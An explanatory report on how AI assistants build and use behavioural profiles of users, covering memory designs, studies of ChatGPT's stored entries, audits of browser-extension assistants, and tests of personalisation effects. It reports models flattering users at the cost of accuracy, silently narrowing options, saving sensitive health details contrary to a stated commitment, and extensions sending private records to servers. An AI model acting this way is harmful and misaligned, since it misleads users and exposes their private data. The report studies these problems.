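# Behavioural profiles of users and AI systems, and the limits on letting them shape responses

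## What is a behavioural profile, and how does it reach a response?

A behavioural profile is a stored summary or score that describes a person or an AI system based on their past behaviour. Lenders and advertisers kept profiles of their customers long before chatbots existed, and a credit score is a familiar example. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now keep them too. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Without added features, the model works only from the current conversation, so developers added memory, which stores details from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. ChatGPT got its first version in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a much-expanded successor. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, dates the first equivalents at Google,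 xAI and Anthropic to 2025.

A behavioural profile is built from behavioural evidence, which is any record of what a user or an AI system did, such as messages, times of use, choices, test results and action logs. If a user sends a message at one in the morning asking whether a missed card payment matters, both the message and the time are behavioural evidence. A user profile describes a person who uses an assistant, and a short one might be "vegetarian, lives near San Francisco". A system profile describes the AI system itself, for instance with a test score showing that a model abandoned a correct answer in 12 of 100 cases after the user objected.

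Personalisation means changing a response because of what the system knows or infers about a particular user, as when an assistant leaves meat out of its dinner suggestions for a vegetarian. It differs from what the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* calls personality, which is an assistant's general manner, such as being cheerful with everybody. An assistant can have a personality without knowing anything about its users.

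Users often ask for personalisation, but they do not always know when they are getting it. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguish personalisation that the user is aware of from personalisation that is hidden. When it is hidden, the user has not been told about it and cannot see it in the response. For example, someone who once mentioned a tight budget might ask for hotels and get a list that omits the more expensive ones, with no note explaining why. The developer Simon Willison had a similar experience in 2025, when he had to restart an experiment after realising that ChatGPT could infer from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, California. On another occasion, the personalisation was easier to notice. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) recounts that he asked for a picture of his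 dog in a pelican costume and got one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign he had not requested.

Emotional profiling means inferring and storing a person's moods, fears, attachments or vulnerabilities, such as a note that a user has been "lonely since the divorce". Some systems do part of this by design. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Cue-CoT, which prompts a language model to extract a user's emotional state and personality from past dialogues and uses the result to shape the next reply.

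### From a chat to a stored label

Suppose a user opens an assistant after midnight on three occasions, first worried about a rent increase, then an overdraft fee, then a missed card payment. Each time the assistant answers with a few facts and a lot of comfort, and the user replies with something like "thanks, I feel better" and logs off. The assistant stores the line "anxious about money, easily reassured". A month later the same user, who does not know about the stored line, asks it to compare two loans of £8,000, both at 7% a year. The three-year loan costs about £247 a month and roughly £890 in total interest. The five-year loan costs about £158 a month and roughly £1,500 in total interest.

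The case is invented, but it has the elements of profiling under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, among them economic situation, reliability and behaviour. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of European data-protection regulators, gives the example of a business that sorts its customers by age to get an overall count. This is not profiling, because the business draws no conclusion about any individual customer. A speeding fine based on a single camera reading need not involve profiling either, but it does if the authority tracks a driver's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly.

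The regulators adopted the Council of Europe's division of profiling into collection, automated analysis, and application to an individual. For assistants, it helps to treat storage as a separate stage, because a guess about a user that comes back in every later chat can have far more effect than one that lasts for a single reply. The four stages are then collection, inference, storage, and application.

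In the loan case, the system collects the messages and their timestamps, which the user never typed. It then infers a description. Most of the problems can arise at this step, because a nurse on night shifts would leave the same timestamps as somebody lying awake over debts. Storage discards most of the evidence. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, calls the memory file "the system's edited version" of what is worth carrying forward, and notes that it is much smaller than the chat history. If the user sorted out the missed payment the next morning, the edited version may well omit that. The last step is application, when the user asks about the loan and the stored description can affect the answer.

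Some entries in a behavioural profile are more reliable than others. The user stated "My rent went up", and the system observed the hour of the message, but "anxious about money" is an inference. "Easily reassured" is even less certain, because it assumes the user was anxious to begin with. If the user was only curious and said thanks out of politeness, there was no anxiety and no reassurance.

Current products commonly draw inferences from earlier memory entries. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. The user stated a plan, and the system inferred that the trip took place. This is mostly useful, since it stops ChatGPT from recommending Singapore takeaways to someone who is back home in California. But if the trip fell through and no later chat mentioned it, the memory could record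 a trip that never happened, in the same flat wording as every other entry. Unless the system records where each entry came from, neither the user nor the model can later distinguish what the user supplied from what the system inferred.

### Notation

Liu and colleagues define a personalised language model as one that picks the most probable response given a query and the user's personal data. In the simplest designs a function first boils that data down to the relevant part, and the system joins the result to the query. The boiled-down part is what is here called the profile. To follow it over time, write xₜ for the user's prompt at step t, pₜ for the profile at that moment and yₜ for the response:

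yₜ = f(xₜ, pₜ)

pₜ₊₁ = g(pₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

f stands for the assistant and g for the rule that updates the profile. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so strictly f gives a range of likely responses. In the first line, the response depends on the prompt and the current profile. In the second, the next profile depends on the old one and on the latest exchange, including the assistant's own contribution. In the loan case, "easily reassured" describes how the user reacted to comfort that the assistant chose to offer. Real systems differ in how often g runs. ChatGPT's early version wrote saved memories during a conversation, whereas the newer process works in the background across many conversations.

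### The routes into a response

The simplest way for a profile to reach a response is as text in the model's context, which is the text the model can take into account at once. The context usually holds more than the user typed. Developers put standing instructions at the top (the system prompt), and the product may add earlier messages, the user's custom instructions or a summary of past chats. The profile "anxious about money, easily reassured" is then a line of text above the loan question, and the model reads the two together. When ChatGPT began to draw on chat history in 2025, OpenAI did not publish how the feature worked. The security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated it in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, and Willison concluded from Rehberger's findings that the product kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and placed it in the system prompt.

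This kind of profile is text, so a user could in principle read all of it, but in practice users see only what the company displays. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a memory summary that users can open and correct, and a Sources list that may appear under a response to show which past chat, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI also warns that the summary can omit details and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. So if a user finds nothing about money worries in the summary, that is some evidence that the assistant has no entry about them, but not proof.

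Retrieval is more selective, because the system searches its stored records for those closest in meaning to the current question and adds only these to the context. A question about loans would pull up the three late-night chats, and a question about pasta probably would not. Liu and colleagues consider this selectivity a strength over long histories, but note that the search sometimes fetches irrelevant material. When the store holds the user's actual words, it is easier to inspect than a label such as "easily reassured", because the user can check a retrieved message against what they remember saying. Willison (2025), reporting Shlok Khemani's reverse-engineering, described Claude's memory at the time as starting each conversation blank and searching the raw chat history only when the user called on it, with no AI-written summaries. Anthropic may have changed the design since.

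Some systems compress a user's behaviour into a string of numbers rather than readable text, and the model receives this string alongside the prompt. Sampson and Bogen point out that the software determines which features go into the string, so it is hard to find out what the string captures, let alone give users control over it.

A profile can also reach a response through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples that changes a model's weights. Researchers have built versions of this that give each user their own small add-on module. Sampson and Bogen report that companies mostly fine-tune for a field or a group of customers, and that fine-tuning for individuals is conceivable but not usual.

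The related method is a personal reward model. A reward model is a second model that scores candidate answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores either to train the assistant or to steer it while it is answering. Nobody gives enough feedback to train one from scratch for themselves alone. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gets round this by treating each person's taste as a weighted mix of scoring functions that all users share:

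R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Only the weights w are specific to the individual. The system learns them from a few examples of which answer that person preferred, using a starting point chosen so that a few examples are enough. If one of the shared functions tracked warmth, a user who kept choosing the more comforting of two replies would end up with a large weight on it, and a soothing loan comparison would then score higher than a blunt one. The system would not store a written description, such as "easily reassured", for the user to find. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an exception, a method that writes a plain-language description of the user, which a person can read, and gives it to the scoring model.

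According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the training methods need a lot of data from each user, risk learning accidental patterns in that data, and take more resources than prompting or retrieval. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so part of that gap probably reflects real differences in taste, but the models' scores are still a weak basis for deciding what a particular person wants.

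The last route changes the rules around the model. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, assigns the account to a group with its own settings. ChatGPT's age prediction works this way. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including the age of the account, the hours when someone is usually active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. If the system estimates that the user may be under 18, it can move the account into a version for teenagers that handles violence, sexual roleplay and dieting content with more care. If the account previously had the adult version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account settings show the current category. This is more notice than the other routes tend to give. The user can see the category and contest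 it, but cannot see how much each signal, such as the hours of activity, counted towards it.

### What users get out of it

The case for profiles is strong, and it starts with continuity. Users don't have to keep explaining the same project to an assistant that remembers it. OpenAI shows two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a generic checklist and leaves the user to work out which equipment is compatible. With memory, it names a trigger made for the camera housing the user already owns. OpenAI picked the example, so it shows what the company is aiming for but is weak evidence of typical performance.

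Profiles can make a system more accessible to some users. Sampson and Bogen mention that people with disabilities who ask for explanations in plain language and people with limited English benefit when the system adapts to them. They add that the same information could lead a system to assume these users are less able and suggest a narrower range of jobs. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the examples of a tutor that tracks which concepts a student has mastered and coding assistants that learn a developer's conventions. It also reports that some researchers think a mental health system has to understand the user's current emotional state to be useful at all, which would make emotional profiling part of the service.

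A profile could also help with the loans. Suppose the user had once said that they cannot pay more than £200 a month. An assistant that remembered this would be right to recommend the five-year loan, because the user could not afford the three-year one. An assistant working from the entry "anxious about money, easily reassured" might recommend the same loan because a smaller monthly figure is more soothing, and say little about the extra £600 or so in interest. Unless the assistant gives its reasons, the user cannot tell which entry led to the recommendation.

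### Keeping a profile and acting on it

A system can keep a profile without letting it affect any response. A profile is kept only for observation if f(xₜ, pₜ) is the same whatever pₜ contains, even while g continues to update pₜ. A profile has influence if some change in pₜ would change the response. The European regulators draw a similar line between profiling in general and decisions based on it. Among those decisions, they distinguish the ones that software makes alone, using the example of an online loan application. The profile has influence whether a human decides on the loan from a profile that software produced, or an algorithm decides and sends out the result with no meaningful human assessment first.

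Keeping a profile only for observation still carries risks. The GDPR covers collecting data for profiles as well as using them, and a stored label can leak, or begin to affect responses if somebody later connects it to the model. Product settings do not always separate storing information from using it. A ChatGPT user who turns Memory off keeps their past chats, from which the product may build new memories if they turn it on again, and OpenAI says that limited safety uses of context continue in rare, high-risk situations whatever the setting. Another control, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. An assistant could comply by never mentioning the user's money worries again, yet still tailor the loan comparison to somebody it has labelled as easily reassured.

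## What do chatbots record and infer about their users, including their feelings?

ChatGPT has stored real labels similar to the invented one, "easily reassured". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,050 entries that ChatGPT wrote to its users' memories, quotes one that describes a user with a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. It quotes another that describes somebody who has been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

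Outsiders cannot normally see such entries because they sit in private accounts. Dash and colleagues obtained them through the GDPR, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through a website that pays people to take part in studies. These users requested their files from OpenAI and donated them. The files log each time ChatGPT called the tool that writes to memory, so the researchers could match every entry to the message that triggered it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 people, averaging about 32 each.

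### Who decides what to save

The original text of OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says that users can ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, but a note added to the same page in April 2025 describes saved memories as the ones "you've asked it to remember". Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages in the donated files for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and traced only 84 entries, or 4%, to messages containing them. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without any request that the search could detect.

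The keyword search could have missed requests, because the terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. For example, it might not have counted an Italian's "ricordati che sono vegetariano" (remember that I'm vegetarian). It could also have counted messages that weren't requests, such as "how can I save money?", which contains a trigger word. The true share of entries that users requested is probably somewhat above 4%. But even if the search missed four out of every five requests, the share would be about 20%, and ChatGPT would still have started most of the entries on its own.

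The 96% figure measures how often ChatGPT took the initiative, not whether users objected. Many would be glad that it had noted a peanut allergy without being told to. Since September 2024, it has also shown users a notice when it updates a saved memory.

### Sensitive entries and OpenAI's rule

Who initiates a memory matters most for health details, because OpenAI had made a specific commitment about them. In 2024 the company said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found much the same commitment on OpenAI's help page in January 2026.

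The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each memory entry along with the GDPR's definition of special-category data. European law protects this data more strictly, and it includes data on health, religion, politics and sexuality. GPT-4o flagged 7% of the entries as fitting the definition. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one flagged entry, and 35% had something about their health in memory.

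Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 entries. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive data, about 60 entries would remain without a visible request. "Steer away from" is a weaker promise than "never", but the steering evidently failed fairly often. The failure rate is uncertain, though. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, averaged over special-category data and ordinary personal data. Because special-category data is rare, a modest rate of labelling errors could change the figure considerably in either direction.

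The 28% figure for personal data in general is almost certainly too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Each of these entries belonged to somebody's account, so the figure should be close to 100%. GPT-4o seems to have looked for entries that identify a person on their own. Names, for instance, appeared in 41% of the entries it flagged.

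Garimella also used a language model to label memories, in a larger collection of 12,112 from 766 users. He found most of them mundane and a small fraction sensitive, which fits the 7% better than the more alarming numbers. Some users want ChatGPT to remember sensitive things. Axios reports that a traveller, Wadsworth Kaplan, asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

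OpenAI has since changed its public wording. Its current help page omits the sentence from January and instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions and records, also has its own memory feature, according to the company's *Health privacy policy*.

### How much of it is psychological?

Dash and colleagues report that 52% of the ChatGPT memory entries contain psychological information. Their categories come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and include desires, intentions, beliefs and knowledge as well as emotions. A note about a user's goals therefore counts, as does an entry recording that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was.

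Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in 14%. Emotions therefore appeared in about 7% of all entries, or roughly 150 entries for 65 people.

The paper's figure of 84% for entries directly grounded in what the user said also needs care, because it is an average of word overlaps. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reported it as the share of entries that could be traced to something a user had said. For each entry, the researchers calculated what fraction of its words also occurred in the user's history. "User is anxious about work" could score well against a long history that contained "anxious" in a question about a dog and "work" in a question about a printer. The history also included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written itself. When the researchers compared each entry with only the message that triggered it, the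 average overlap was 47%.

In a better test from the same paper, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all. ChatGPT had taken some of the 9% from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see when judging. Others were guesses. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been making a playlist for a friend.

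In this collection, most entries were faithful to the text, but nearly a quarter went at least one step beyond it. The donors were volunteers, mostly men, who had used ChatGPT enough to qualify, so the proportions may differ for other users.

### How ChatGPT's memory works now

The donated entries were all saved memories. The study did not cover what ChatGPT had gathered from past chats through a background process that began in April 2025, so it shows only part of what ChatGPT stored about these people.

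Since June 2026 OpenAI has been moving users from the list of saved memories to a summary that the background process keeps updating. OpenAI says the summary can draw on past chats, custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and country. There is no separate limit on how much of the chat history ChatGPT can refer to. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

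Dash and colleagues could trace saved memories because each had a date and a triggering message. A line in a summary drawn from forty conversations may not come from any single message, so a study of memory would have to look for something else. It is also harder to tell whether the user asked for it to be recorded, since the process OpenAI describes is meant to pick up context without explicit requests.

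An experiment by Dash and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when a system draws on more of the conversation. They trained open models, which anyone can download and run, to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then applied them both to messages ChatGPT had saved memories from and to messages it had passed over. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The researchers had first removed messages with nothing personal in them, so these shares would be lower across everything people type. But the models produced entries from thousands of messages for which ChatGPT had saved nothing, so even a similar share would mean many more sensitive entries in total.

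They also built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis, which no longer reveals that the user is the one trying to quit. In a small test on about 36 questions, almost all the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed similar in meaning. This works for general advice, but it would not have worked for the traveller's question about a fifth vaccination, which depended on her own lab results.

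### What browser assistants pick up

A chatbot on its own website receives what people type or upload, but an assistant installed as a browser extension could read every page they visit. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular assistants of this second kind for Chrome, including Sider, Monica, Merlin and Perplexity's extension.

The researchers first logged into their own accounts on sites such as a university health portal and asked each assistant to summarise the page. Several assistants sent medical records to their companies' servers. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's refund page. Harpa collected health records, student records and private messages, although it was listed in the Chrome store as not collecting user data. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's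 address. Its server then tried to fetch the page but could not log in as the user, so it did not receive the private content.

The researchers then tested whether the assistants built profiles covering five attributes (location, age, gender, wealth and interests), using the persona of a rich man in his thirties from southern California who likes horses. In one version, they typed the facts into a search or the chat, for example that the user owned a $100 million mansion and a private jet, and then asked "Am I rich?" Four of the ten assistants (Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot: AI Assistant) answered correctly on all five attributes. These four also included horse-related activities in a holiday plan, even in a new browser tab. Harpa got all five right in the original tab but lost them in the new one. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no sign of a profile.

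This mostly tests whether an assistant retains what it has been told, because getting from a private jet to "rich" takes very little inference. In a more revealing version, the researchers visited ten web pages that hinted at the same facts, without typing anything about the user. The assistants did much worse. MaxAI inferred the user's age and interest in horses, and retained both in a new tab. Merlin inferred only the interest. When the researchers also asked for a summary of each page, Copilot: AI Assistant inferred the user's location and interest and retained both in a new tab. No assistant correctly identified the user's gender or wealth from browsing or summaries alone.

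Sider and Monica answered yes to the questions about age and horses even in the control condition, where nobody had given them any information. Vekaria and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the questions as evidence, for example by taking "Do I like equestrian sports?" as a sign that the user does. Some of the apparent profiling by these two assistants may therefore be an artefact.

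In this audit, persistence means that an assistant still had the information in a new tab during the same session. This doesn't show whether the assistant would still have it a month later. However, Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant kept the full chat history in browser storage that can survive closing the browser, and that history could be used to build a longer-lasting profile. These findings apply to the versions available at the time, which the companies may have changed.

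### Getting a feeling out of a text

When users don't say how they feel, the model has to infer it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes these inferences visible. Their example starts with a woman asking for help with a sick note to her manager, mentioning that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client some work that night.

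The tool first extracts the note, the fever and the promise to the client as plain facts. A language model then infers from them that she may feel work pressure while sick, and assigns this inference a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity score of 84%. She had not mentioned pressure. The model drew on general knowledge of jobs, managers and illness, so in a sense the inference is as much about people in her position as about her. Someone who enjoys the project and is bored in bed could send the same message. The confidence score doesn't show whether the inference is true of her, because it is the model's own estimate and not a record of how often such guesses are right.

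Language models infer facts about people more easily than moods. Vekaria and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues in which a language model guessed private attributes from people's online posts, and its first guess was right 85% of the time. A researcher can check a guess about someone's home town by looking it up, but it is much less clear what to check a guess about their mood against.

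The available figures don't directly measure how often chatbots infer users' feelings correctly. GPT-4o agreed with human labellers 93% of the time on the theory-of-mind categories, but both were deciding only whether a sentence mentions a mental state. "User has been feeling lonely at times" mentions one, whether or not the user was lonely. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants rated 77% of the inferences about themselves as accurate, 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, and about 16% as inaccurate. Those inferences included interests and goals as well as psychological traits, and participants had picked out half of them because they stood out. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anybody. The 77% figure therefore roughly indicates how often people recognise themselves in a profile, but provides little evidence of how often a model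 detects anxiety correctly.

This matters because companies act on such readings. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now looks for subtle signs of risk that emerge over time, so that it can respond more safely to people in distress. But Mint points out that the Self-Portrait findings are not evidence that ChatGPT measures typing speed or hesitation, or keeps a hidden, constantly updated psychological assessment of each user.

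### How a mood turns into a trait

Psychologists distinguish states, such as feeling nervous before an interview, from traits, such as being a nervous person. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to be about lasting things like goals and preferences, in line with OpenAI's policy of favouring durable details over short-lived ones. This reduces the number of moods in memory, but it may make those that are saved more misleading, because a person or model reading them has some reason to assume they were worth keeping.

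Suppose a user writes "I'm dreading tomorrow's presentation". A memory entry has to make sense after the presentation is over, so it is natural to generalise. "User gets anxious about public speaking" is a more useful note than "User was anxious on 3 March", but it is also a much bigger claim, and the message supports only the smaller one.

Once a chatbot has recorded that someone is worried, not much would correct the record. People open a chatbot when they are worried and rarely come back to report that they have stopped worrying. OpenAI's new system can revise its record of a planned trip once the travel date has passed, but a bad month has no scheduled end. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants complained that if she mentioned something once, the system would hold on to it like "a large core memory". In Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good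 Thing*, Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that chatbots build a story about who someone is and present it back as fact, which can make a passing insecurity seem more real to that person.

### Other people's facts, old facts and guesses

Other entries describe the wrong person. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the researchers' tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It gave another participant the wrong name, taken from unrelated text. Others found inferences based on someone else's use of the same account. These mistakes came from the tool, not from ChatGPT's own memory, but any system that reads pasted text and shared accounts faces the same ambiguity about whom the text describes. Google has acknowledged a similar problem with its Gemini assistant, giving the hypothetical case of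 a man whose photo library is full of golf courses because his son plays.

In other cases the system misread why the user had asked. One participant had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business" and got a profile that listed acting as an interest. Another had made a single request, which the system recorded as a habit. This is the Nirvana problem again. It seems hard to avoid entirely, because people use chatbots for homework, for work, for friends and out of curiosity, and seldom say which.

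OpenAI discusses outdated facts more openly than any other kind of error. It has admitted that saved memories tended to go out of date and eventually become wrong. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes it as saying that they could also contradict one another. The new system does better on tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. The new system still gets about a quarter of the time-dependent cases wrong.

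A stored fact can also be true and up to date and still not belong in the answer. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule, and again when he complained about a bad day at work. It also applied his weight-loss plan to restaurant tips on a holiday when he didn't plan to diet. A chatbot sent Mike Taylor, a British consultant living in New Jersey, to a bar for a "proper pint", although he had moved to America partly for the American bars. The stored facts were right, so correcting them would not have helped either man. Del Rosario now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and Taylor has turned memory off.

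But Del Rosario also said it feels good to be seen, even by a chatbot. He had lost his mother as well as his marriage, and sometimes the chatbot was the only one he had told about all of it.

### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues found similarly mixed reactions when they showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Each person rated about twelve inferences, 215 in all. Half were inferences that had stood out to the participant, and half were those the tool had scored as most sensitive. The average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5, and participants were more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

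People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, while the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17. One woman reacted to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she had not realised that it could be inferred from her earlier chats.

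Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those were not worth the system knowing. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. An inference about another participant's perseverance while caring for someone and studying reminded her of a painful period, and she was startled at how much she had told OpenAI. The accurate inferences that made people most uncomfortable tended to concern emotional subjects, unpublished work, and details of identity that could expose them to discrimination.

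Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. People were more protective of inferences about their relationships than about their interests. The exact averages deserve little weight, because there were 18 participants and most were daily users of language models and comfortable with AI. People who distrust chatbots would probably not have signed up to share their chat history.

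The questionnaire described the company's own use as improving conversations, which sounds harmless but could include many practices. To one interview participant, a visible recommendation, much like an advertisement, seemed less intrusive than a system that used what it had inferred about them to change how it talked to them. They said of the second practice, "I think that's when it gets creepy."

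## When does a profile change an answer without the user knowing?

Sometimes a user can tell that an assistant has used their profile. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the profile of a retired police officer and asked how GDP differs from GNP. The model explained both correctly, then suggested thinking of GDP as similar to a city's crime statistics, "given your background as a retired police officer". The remark is useless, but the user can see it and ignore it. If a model had used the same profile to drop several suitable trips from a list of holiday ideas, the user would have seen a shorter list with no sign that the profile had affected it.

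This example comes from PRISK, an evaluation that measures both kinds of effect in 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a user profile, with passages retrieved from past conversations, and with both the profile and the passages. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, profession, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers wrote past conversations that touched on the subject of the question but did not help to answer it. For a question about the causes of the French Revolution, a past conversation might mention that the user had been to Paris and enjoyed the food.

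Irrelevant personalisation means using personal details unnecessarily, as in the police officer example. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no unnecessary references. The researchers then converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers measured preference narrowing by combining 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles. They pooled all the options in the answers, marked which would be useful to each user, and calculated the share of those useful options that each answer included.

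The last measure was sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The grading model compared each answer with a generic one and gave higher scores to answers that had drifted less towards the user's preferences.

Averaging the published scores over the 13 models gives:

| Measure (0–100, higher is better) | No information about the user | Profile and past conversations | Fall in points |
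|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalisation | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues report these falls as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are differences in points on each scale, so the last one does not mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. On the original five-point scale, the average grade for resisting sycophancy fell from about 4.5 to 2.0. On the narrowing measure, when the model answered without personal information, it included about eight out of ten options that would have been useful to the user, compared with about four when it had the profile and past conversations.

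Results also varied widely between models. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant personalisation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Factual accuracy fell much less than the other measures. On standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%.

PRISK is a stress test that gave the model a full profile whether or not the question called for one, and included past conversations to elicit these problems. Its scores therefore don't measure how often the problems occur in a product that selects what to retrieve. Six people checked 102 of the automated judgements and endorsed between 84% and 90% of them, depending on the measure. But for irrelevant personalisation and sycophancy, they reviewed the grading model's score and reasons, which made it easier to agree than if they had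 judged the responses independently.

### Removing the remark but not the effect

In one PRISK experiment, the researchers asked models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and past conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no information about the user. The instruction removed most of the remarks that could have alerted a user to the profile, but the profile still narrowed the options almost as much as before.

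Sycophancy was also hard to remove. The same instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 20.3 to 48.0, about a third of the way back to the 99.5 it scored with no information about the user.

A profile contributed more to sycophancy than past conversations did. In a statistical model of 800 graded answers, adding the profile lowered the grade by 2.08 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.56 for adding past conversations. The researchers had designed the past conversations to be unhelpful, while the profile stated what the user preferred, so the smaller drop doesn't show that memory is mostly harmless. Wang and colleagues cite a study with human participants by Jain and colleagues, which found that earlier interactions with a chatbot can increase its sycophancy.

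The stated preference seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers reversed it, say from favouring A to favouring B, 94.8% of the responses flipped. Most other details in the profile mattered less. In a separate test, the researchers took questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried them with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of these questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. Sycophancy depended on a few particular profiles for only 5.5% of the questions.

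A model can be sycophantic without any profile. Wang and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Without other information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the user's side in 67.5% of cases where the user was clearly at fault. Adding a profile increased this sycophancy by 19.5%, so deleting the profile would have left most of it.

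### Politics inferred from four opinions

The preferences in PRISK were explicit. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would adapt to political views it had to infer. They created a Republican persona and a Democratic one, each with four opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and never named a party. They gave ChatGPT these opinions either through its memory or through custom instructions, the box where users describe themselves. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account that had neither the memories nor the custom instructions.

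When asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT put climate change first for the Democratic persona and the neutral account. It put conflict first and the environment third for the Republican persona with memory. The Republican persona with custom instructions got a list that omitted climate change and included technological disruption and misinformation as one of the three problems. When this persona asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT's answer included securing borders and enforcing immigration laws, although none of the four opinions concerned immigration.

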